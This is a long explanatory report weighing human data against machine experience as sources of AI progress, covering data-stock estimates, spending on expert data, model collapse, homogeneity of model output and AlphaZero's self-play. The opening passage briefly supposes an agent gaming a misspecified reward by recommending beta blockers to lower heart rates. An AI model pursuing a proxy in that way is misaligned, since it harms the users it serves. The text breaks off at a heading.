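**Rewards outside games are hard to specify.** Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents never moved from games to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and most seem ill-defined. They reply that the world is full of measurable signals, including costs, error rates, crop yields, exam results and energy use. But the main difficulty is finding a measure that matches what people want. An agent rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such failures and correct the reward step by step, though they offer no guarantee that it will end up matching what people want. This might work for fitness advice, but it looks much less promising where the harm takes years to appear or falls on someone other than the user.

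**Real interaction is slow and expensive.** A computer can play a game of Go in seconds, but Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug needs real trials, however clever its design. If each round of an experiment takes six months, a laboratory can run only 20 rounds in succession between now and 2036. It can run more experiments in each round, but it has to wait for their results before using them in the next. Agents can avoid some of the delay by working in software, or by planning with a world model if the model is accurate enough. Trials that people run take just as long, so cost is a better reason than delay to expect people to remain the main source of novelty. People already produce a vast number of observations in their ordinary lives that AI developers don't have to pay for, whereas developers would have to buy and maintain a robot or an automated laboratory.

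**Starting from nothing wastes what people already know.** This objection applies more to Ineffable than to the essay. EQT, a private equity firm that has invested in Ineffable, replies with an example from biology. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, points out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate, only creatures acting in the world and surviving or not. That is good evidence that intelligence can arise without a teacher, but poor evidence that this can happen within a decade, since evolution took billions of years and took place across the whole planet.

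Language is a particularly hard case for a system that begins without human data. A group of agents might invent their own language, and it might well share some universal structure with ours, such as recursion, which a system can discover by computation without copying it from anyone. But nothing in mathematics or physics makes "dog" the English word for a dog. Vocabulary depends on human convention, as do laws, currencies and the rules of tennis. A superlearner could learn these conventions by talking to people once it was already clever, but people would then be supplying the data.

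**Other people are part of the environment.** rustj presents other minds as a difficulty for the era of experience. Most tasks that users care about involve someone else, such as a customer, patient or colleague, and an agent can observe what these people do but not what they think. It could learn a good deal by trial and error, as children do, but errors that would be harmless in a game can lose a customer or injure a patient. Records of what people have done, and what they said about it, let a system learn without making all those mistakes itself.

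Developers might also hold back for practical reasons. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems may be harder to interpret if they abandon human ways of thinking. Customers and regulators could insist on systems whose reasoning they can read, even if other systems learned faster.

### Where the two positions part

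Neither side has stated its case as a list of testable predictions, so most entries in this table are inferences from their arguments. The column on human data follows the moderate version of the case for human data.

Despite their opposing slogans, both sides expect model-written text to be a poor substitute for contact with the world, which puts them at odds with developers who rely heavily on such text. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without this contact would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues could have used the same phrase about language models.

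| Disputed point | If human data stays the main source | If experience takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Does computation create information? | It draws out consequences of what people have recorded, some of them valuable, but the supply of useful ones shrinks without new facts and problems from people. | Computation combined with feedback, from a proof checker or a game for example, keeps producing useful results that no person has recorded. |
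| Is the human supply sufficient? | Yes, if developers pay for it. New expert work and everyday records keep improving the best models. | No. In mathematics, coding and science, each new batch of human data helps the best models less than the one before. |
| Can model-written text replace human text? | Only in part. Models that learn mostly from it lose touch with rare facts and recent changes. | Not with a fixed method of generating it, which the learner soon overtakes. Data from interaction replaces human text instead. |
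| Does trial and error exceed its human starting point? | Sometimes, where answers are easy to check. Elsewhere it mostly makes abilities learned from people more reliable. | Yes, and by a growing margin. Agents find strategies that models trained only on human data would practically never produce. |
| Can machines collect facts about the world themselves? | They log physical measurements, but people still run most experiments and remain the source on opinions, feelings and institutions. | Agents choose and run many experiments themselves, and their records become the main source of new scientific data. |

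## How much new human data there will be

The best-known estimate of the supply of human data is Epoch AI's figure of about 300 trillion tokens, which covers only public text. Much of that total is the same text counted several times. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), the paper behind the estimate, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expect language models to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

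### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index, which they used as a proxy for the searchable web. They measured how often each of 100 words appears in a large sample of web pages, searched Google for each word, and calculated the index size from the number of results. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their central estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

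Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied the average amount of plain text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. A token takes up about four bytes. With $N$ pages, $B$ bytes per page and $T$ tokens per byte, the raw stock is

$$S = N \times B \times T \approx (2.5\times10^{11}) \times 7{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 4.4\times10^{14},$$

or 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

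Most of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. In one of those experiments, the best model was trained on a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the best tenth.

Training on the same text more than once raises the figure again, because a model still learns something from a second or third pass, though less each time. The research behind the estimate puts the maximum gain at the equivalent of 3 to 15 times as much data. The estimate uses a cap of 5 because the upper end would take an impractical number of passes.

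A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens. Counting each token four times, once per training pass, gives 400 trillion, roughly where the paper projects that supply and demand will cross. The published summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The published figure therefore probably represents about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, since repeated passes over the same page can improve a model but add no new facts.

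For demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extends the growth of training sets between 2010 and 2024, about 2.4 times a year, from a starting point of around 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from computing power. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to use about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the model's adjustable weights), which means that the data requirement $D$ grows with the square root of the computing $C$, measured in arithmetic operations:

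$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

In the median projection, demand for training data reaches the stock of human data in 2028, with a training run of about $5\times10^{28}$ operations. The 80% interval is 2026 to 2032.

Developers often depart from the 20-token rule. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth "overtraining" one on more data than the rule recommends. At five times the recommended tokens per parameter, the same computing budget uses $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much data, and the date moves earlier, to 2027. At 100 times, it would have been 2025.

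### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

Disclosed training sets have grown quickly but remain well below 300 trillion tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 (2024) on 15.6 trillion. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion, including images, for Llama 4 Scout. Newer sets are not always larger. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nemotron, a family of corpora that Nvidia shares with other developers. Part of that model's training data is synthetic, so the total overstates the amount of human text.

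Many of the strongest models come from companies that don't publish these figures, but we can check indirectly by looking at the computing power used in training. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. In the 2024 projection, the stock is fully used when training runs reach a hundred times that size. The computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

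That would fit the 2028 date if the extra computing went into pre-training, but much of it now goes into reinforcement learning, which doesn't require more web text. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and its gains over 18 months came only from post-training and reinforcement learning. The stock of text may therefore last longer than projected.

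Epoch AI doesn't appear to have changed its estimate, as none of the ten entries in its *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 revises it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have already exhausted all human data. The numbers contradict this claim for public text as a whole, but Musk may be closer to the truth about the best public text, since 40 trillion tokens is a large fraction of 100 trillion.

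Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to continue after the stock runs out. They calculate that training larger models on the same text could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before levelling off. They also expect synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to make up for the shortage of text.

### The yearly flow

Old text can't contain next year's news, so the forecast about novelty depends more on how much new data people produce each year than on how much already exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from the user statistics of large platforms that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Search engines can't reach most of it.

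The searchable web grows much more slowly, by 0% to 10% a year. At 10%, it would gain 51 trillion raw tokens a year, of which 5 to 20 trillion would pass the same quality filter. Even at 0% there would be new text, because 2% to 16% of links break every year and new pages must be replacing the lost ones. A developer who has kept old crawls also still has the pages that disappeared.

This flow is too small to keep up with the demand for training data. Ten years of growth at 10% would multiply the stock by 2.6, which is about how much training sets have grown in a single year. But the flow is more than sufficient as a source of news. If only one usable token in a thousand recorded something new about the world, there would still be 5 billion such tokens a year at the low end of the range, or about the length of 40,000 books. A shortage of human text would limit the size of training sets long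 before it left models uninformed about current events.

### Text outside the public web

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, though they warn that their platform estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Adding both to the public web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy, the text is probably worse than web text on average, and rival companies own different parts of it. Meta is a partial exception, since it owns several of the platforms. It has said that Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant.

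Licences let developers use some material that they otherwise couldn't get or would risk a lawsuit by using. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Each buyer needs to pay for an archive only once, but a site where people keep posting can charge for access every year, so renewal prices would be good evidence of what the new posts are worth.

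Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of human data. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. If users typed one word for every ten they received, they wrote about 3.7 trillion words to OpenAI's models that year. Much of that must be repetitive, but a user's correction of a chatbot's mistake is likely to be more useful than an ordinary web page, because it shows developers where the current model fails. Users write these corrections without being paid, and write more of them as use grows.

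### What reduces the supply

Website owners can ask AI crawlers to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the request. In *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. Restrictions added in a single year covered at least 5% of its tokens, but at least 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources. New facts are most likely to appear on those sites, so the restrictions limit access to new data far more than to existing data.

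People may also write less in public because chatbots answer their questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the programming site Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Some of the missing questions are presumably in chat logs that only the AI company can read, but the answers that other programmers would have posted were never written.

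AI systems also write a growing share of what does appear. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and in 2025 reported that AI had written about half of the new ones since late 2024. By Graphite's own tests, the detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI articles. If it flags 50% of articles and those error rates are right, the true share is

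$$\frac{0.50-0.042}{0.994-0.042}\approx 48\%,$$

so errors of this size hardly matter. Graphite measured the second rate on articles that it had generated itself, however, and text that a person has edited may be harder to detect. Blocking also distorts the sample, because human-written sites that exclude Common Crawl are missing from it. If the same share applied to all new pages, the usable human flow would be nearer 2.5 to 10 trillion tokens a year than 5 to 20 trillion. Whether the other half harms models that train on it is a separate question.

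### What laboratories buy from people

Paying people to write ordinary text would not fill the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers instead buy small amounts of work on things their models do badly. *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes one supplier where specialists in fields such as coding, law and medicine devise scenarios, tasks and grading rules, and AI does much of the checking.

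Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* explains that these combine a task, the software through which a model acts, and a grading rubric. An environment for bookkeeping, for example, might contain a copy of an accounting program, a month of invoices to reconcile, and a check on the final balance. A model can attempt the task thousands of times, so the developer gets much more out of the expert work that went into it.

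Estimates of spending on RL environments differ greatly. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since Wing's covers only some suppliers and Anthropic may not have spent what it discussed.

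More information is available about companies that recruit experts, though nearly all of it comes from the companies or from unnamed sources. Mercor has the highest reported sales in the table below. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) reports that it was paying professionals up to $200 an hour. The work ranges from financial analysis to explaining internet memes, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* notes that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, so its sales are much larger than the income it keeps.

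Several of the other figures are second-hand. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) repeats The Information's account of a Mercor financial document. Inc. Russia repeats TechCrunch's reporting on Micro1, a smaller rival of Mercor, and NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. "Annualised" sales are recent sales scaled up to a full year.

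| Date | Company | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Mercor | Over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors | Business Insider, via Minfin |
| January–June 2026 | Mercor | $614 million in revenue, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models | Financial document reported by The Information, via 茄子 |
| July 2026 | Mercor | $2 billion in annualised sales; over $4 million a day to contractors | Foody for sales, Bloomberg for pay, via Outlook Business |
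| August 2026 | Micro1 | $500 million in annualised gross sales, up from $100 million eight months earlier | TechCrunch's unnamed source, via Inc. Russia |
| September 2026 | Snorkel AI | Over $350 million in annualised revenue, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier | The company, via CNA |
| November 2026 | Mercor | $3 billion in annualised gross sales; valuation of $20 billion | Foody and the company, via NDTV |
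| November 2026 | Surge AI | Valuation of about $24 billion | Forbes estimate, via NDTV |

### What the spending shows

The prices imply that some human data has a very high marginal value. If Mercor's contractors receive two-thirds of $3 billion, they earn $2 billion a year, enough for 20 million hours of work at $100 an hour. Even if they typed 40 words a minute without pausing to think, they would produce only about 60 billion tokens. That is half a percent of Motif 3's training set, at more than three cents a token. Developers can generate synthetic text for far less, so they must believe that the experts supply something it lacks. But developers use some of this data to test models, and test results may influence their next decisions without the data being used directly for training.

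Data still accounts for a small part of what AI costs. The latest annualised figures for Mercor, Micro1 and Snorkel, plus the $1 billion Inc. Russia gives for their competitor Handshake, total nearly $5 billion, excluding Surge and Scale. A single data centre used by Anthropic has capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Villalobos and colleagues suggested in 2024 that spending on data would overtake spending on computing if data became the bottleneck, so by that standard it isn't the bottleneck yet.

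Demand for human data could also fall sharply later, even though spending is high today. Foody expects millions of people to spend the next decade teaching machines judgement and taste, but he says the purpose is to teach an agent a task once so that it can do it a million times. If that works, each purchase reduces the need for another like it. In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), he argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Total demand could grow in this way if developers keep moving on to harder tasks, and Mercor's growth so far fits this. But its sales would also grow for years if developers were working through a long but finite list of occupations, and would fall only near the end of the list.

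Mercor expects foundation model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, 茄子 reports. Their spending with Mercor would still rise if its total revenue grew more than about 2.7 times. According to the same report, Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to 44%. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future all the data that laboratories find valuable will have some human input and will also need automation. Both companies have a financial interest in human expertise staying valuable, but both plan to use less of it in each product they sell.

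## What happens when models train on model-written text

If AI systems write about half of the new articles on the web, as Graphite's figures suggest, developers who keep collecting web pages will train their next models partly on the output of earlier ones. Many developers also deliberately generate training text with models. The main danger in both cases is model collapse, in which successive models lose variety and accuracy.

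### How repeated copying loses information

Model collapse can happen without a language model. Suppose a program draws $M$ numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), estimates the curve's mean and variance from them, draws $M$ new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats. The variance measures how widely the numbers spread. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance comes out a little low on average. After $n$ rounds the expected variance is

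$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)^n \sigma_0^2.$$

With $M = 100$, an average of about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects the bias in the estimated variance, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Although the variance averaged over many runs then stays constant, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round adds a random error, and nothing in the loop pulls the estimate back towards the original.

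Larger samples slow model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives an upper limit on the number of training rounds before collapse becomes nearly certain, and this limit grows in proportion to the sample size. A corpus of billions of documents would therefore keep its overall spread for a very long time.

Rare facts are much more likely to be lost. If one document in a million mentions a fact, even a model that has learned the distribution perfectly has a 37% chance of omitting it from a million documents. If it does, a successor trained only on those documents can't recover the fact. Some facts will be this rare however large the corpus is, and many new facts, such as a town council's latest decision, start out on only a handful of pages.

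### Replacing human text and adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on this generated text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

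When Shumailov and colleagues kept no original text after the first round, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Even the degraded models did far better than OPT-125m before any fine-tuning, which had a perplexity of 115, so they had learned much of the task from model-written text. But later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned the highest probability, along with some errors that it would almost never have made. The researchers conclude that records of real human interactions with AI systems will become more valuable.

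This experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The model was tiny, and it generated text with beam search, which favours likely continuations and so reduces variety by itself. The more damaging version also threw away all the human text after one round, which developers have no reason to do.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each model write an equally large set of new stories, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or combined the two. The table gives the loss, a measure of prediction error, on held-out stories. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so a low temperature makes its writing more predictable.

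| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, stories added | Round 4, stories replaced | Round 10, stories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same model at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

For the first model, ten rounds of replacing the old stories with new ones raised perplexity from about 6 to 18, whereas adding the new stories to the old ones slightly improved its predictions. The amount of data does not explain the whole difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4 when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely synthetic ones.

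They explain the result with linear regression, in which a program fits a straight-line relationship between $d$ inputs and an output from $T$ noisy examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

When the data accumulate, round $i$ supplies only a fraction $1/i$ of the total, so the noise from each new round has less effect. The sum of the squares of these fractions stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

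GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories used in the language experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether models preserve rare facts from human text. In an experiment on images of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated pictures.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also count collapse as avoided if the error stays within a fixed limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies a stricter test by comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, the error after ten rounds of adding synthetic data is 1.55 times its starting value. Ten times as much natural data would have cut the error to less than a tenth of that starting value.

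If training used no new human data but kept the old, it would resemble the experiments in which data accumulate, so models probably wouldn't collapse. But they would miss the improvement that new human data would have brought, and unchecked synthetic data would not make up for it.

### How much fresh human data is enough

In the bell-curve example, a modest amount of fresh data is enough to preserve most of the variance. If 10 of the 100 numbers in every round are fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. With one fresh draw per round, it settles at about 66%. But a bell curve has only a mean and a variance to estimate, while a small fresh sample of language would miss an enormous number of rare words and facts.

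Results on more complicated models conflict. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites stability guarantees that require an accurate first model and a high share of real data in each round, but also work in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. It suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says that keeping all the old data prevents collapse only under further mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed shares of real data appear insufficient, and its own analysis puts the amount needed above what earlier work implied.

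The most pessimistic result is "strong model collapse", a 2024 finding by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), training data that is as little as 0.1% synthetic can stop a model from getting better at handling new cases. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, give the figure as 1% and note that the finding's language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories. Pre-training seems to have kept improving despite the AI-written articles already on the web, which suggests that the result doesn't apply to every model and every kind of synthetic text. But recent progress has owed so much to post-training that it is hard to be certain.

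None of this work gives a threshold that developers could apply to a large commercial model. A single threshold may not exist, because it would depend on the synthetic text's quality and purpose.

Developers also have much more control over text they generate than over text they find. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, observes that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels showing which examples are correct. A developer may meet all of these conditions when generating solutions to mathematics problems but none when downloading anonymous web pages. Human text with a reliable record of its origin could therefore sell for more than other text, even if the web keeps growing.

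### How developers use model-written text

The most conservative method is to rewrite existing pages, as SYNTH's makers did with Wikipedia. A model turns a messy web page into clear prose, or into questions and answers. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a related system, SynthLLM, which turns ordinary pre-training documents into training material for mathematical reasoning.

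In textbook-style generation, a model writes new lessons and exercises on a given topic. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach popular. The approach depends more on what the generating model learned in training, so any mistakes the model makes end up in the lessons.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student can learn a lot that is new to it, but copying alone can't give it any knowledge the teacher lacks. Distillation is therefore excellent for producing cheap models but much less useful for improving the best one.

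Models can also improve a corpus without writing any of it. To build the FineWeb-Edu corpus, researchers had Meta's Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value, then used the ratings to train a smaller program that filtered the rest. Yang and colleagues report that the filtering raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 12% over unfiltered text. A tool called Craw4LLM uses similar ratings to decide which pages to download. It achieved over 95% of the best attainable performance after visiting 21% of the addresses.

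Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran a controlled comparison of rewriting and textbook generation. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text.

| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
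| Web pages rewritten as clear prose | No significant gain over web text | With one-third synthetic text, reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on large data budgets | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | No significant gain over web text | Similar speed-up | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| Newly written textbooks | Notably worse than web text | One-third beat web text after about 20 billion tokens; two-thirds did worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in larger ones |

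As with SYNTH, the model mainly improved the presentation of facts already in the original pages, so the 30% figure does not measure the share of knowledge that came from a machine.

A test of different generators supports this interpretation. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and its clear-prose version was consistently worse. If the benefit had come mainly from what the generator knew, the largest generator should have helped most.

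The speed-up might be smaller for commercial developers, who start from carefully filtered text that rewriting can improve less. Kang and colleagues also found that high shares of synthetic text worked less well for larger models. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results can't rule out gradual damage over several generations. They also judged the models mainly on predicting English text other than code and mathematics, and their results don't show the best mixture for a model a hundred times as large.

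Public information about 2026 models doesn't settle the matter either. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes Nvidia's software for generating training data, cites sets of invented personas that match real-world distributions and are used in Nemotron training. Prompting a model with many different personas presumably makes its text more varied, although the variety comes partly from real population data. Nvidia's personas, like the reports on Yandex's model and Motif 3, show that synthetic text is widely used, but measuring how much human text it replaces would require training runs with different mixtures of the two.

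### Loss of variety

A model can become less varied without becoming less accurate. If it compares time to a river whenever anyone asks for a metaphor, no single answer is wrong, but a developer who collects a million of its answers gets very few ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are to 100 open-ended requests that real users had made of chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 leading models, converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models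 produced the same nine words.

The similarity between models limits how much variety a developer can gain by using several of them to generate synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but they can't check either because the companies keep their training details secret.

Their numbers look less alarming against a better baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. That score seems extraordinary only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. The pairs in the original work still exceeded 0.8 two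 to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, so some sameness remains after this correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The result is hard to interpret because neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect answers from people online, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

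Attempts to restore variety have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens meant to produce more diverse text, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five generally raised the measured diversity. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified.

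The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, however. The share of answers too unclear to classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. The rewordings seem to have spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already produced, with little sign that the rewordings added new ones.

Human-written data could also become less varied. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which argue that people's collective output could narrow if they rely on models for creative work. Text that a person wrote with a chatbot's help might then be less useful for training than text a person wrote alone, even if both are labeled as human-written.

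### What checking adds

A model that trains on its own output without any outside check is more likely to get worse than better, at least in simple cases. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies a program that repeatedly estimates the mean of a bell curve from its own samples. The chance that its final estimate is better than its first is always below one half. Drawing more samples each round brings that chance closer to one half, but starting with more real data doesn't change it.

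A verifier can improve these odds, because rejecting wrong answers adds information the model didn't have. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on the whole unchecked set and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written set. This is the best evidence that model-written text can replace human examples, but it applies only where a reliable check exists.

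The check also determines how much the model can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering brings gains at first, but that over many rounds the model converges on the knowledge encoded in the verifier, including any bias. A proof checker is a good verifier because it can correctly judge proofs that nobody has written yet, whereas a model that grades essays favors some styles and misses some flaws.

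Model-written text can therefore make known facts easier to learn, pass on a stronger model's skills and, with a good verifier, provide almost unlimited practice. None of these experiments shows it supplying new contingent facts. A model could write a thousand plausible accounts of last night's council meeting, but no verifier could pick out the true one without a record of the meeting.

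## What self-play in games has produced

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play alone. The rules of each game determine who has won, so they serve as a perfect verifier.

### How AlphaZero learns

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a loop that starts from a neural network with random weights:

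1. The network takes a position $s$ and gives each move a probability, listed in $\mathbf{p}$. It also gives the position a value $v$, its estimate of the final result.
2. A tree search looks ahead from the position. In each of many simulations it follows moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to good values and that it hasn't yet tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
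3. The program picks moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$, and the updated network plays the next games.

The loss is

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

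Suppose the network gives a move a 5% probability, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and devotes 40% of its simulations to it. Training then raises the 5% towards 40%. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to examine the positions that follow.

Most of AlphaZero's hardware went into producing data. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, which trained on almost 3 billion positions over the whole run (counting repeats). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training.

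### With and without human games

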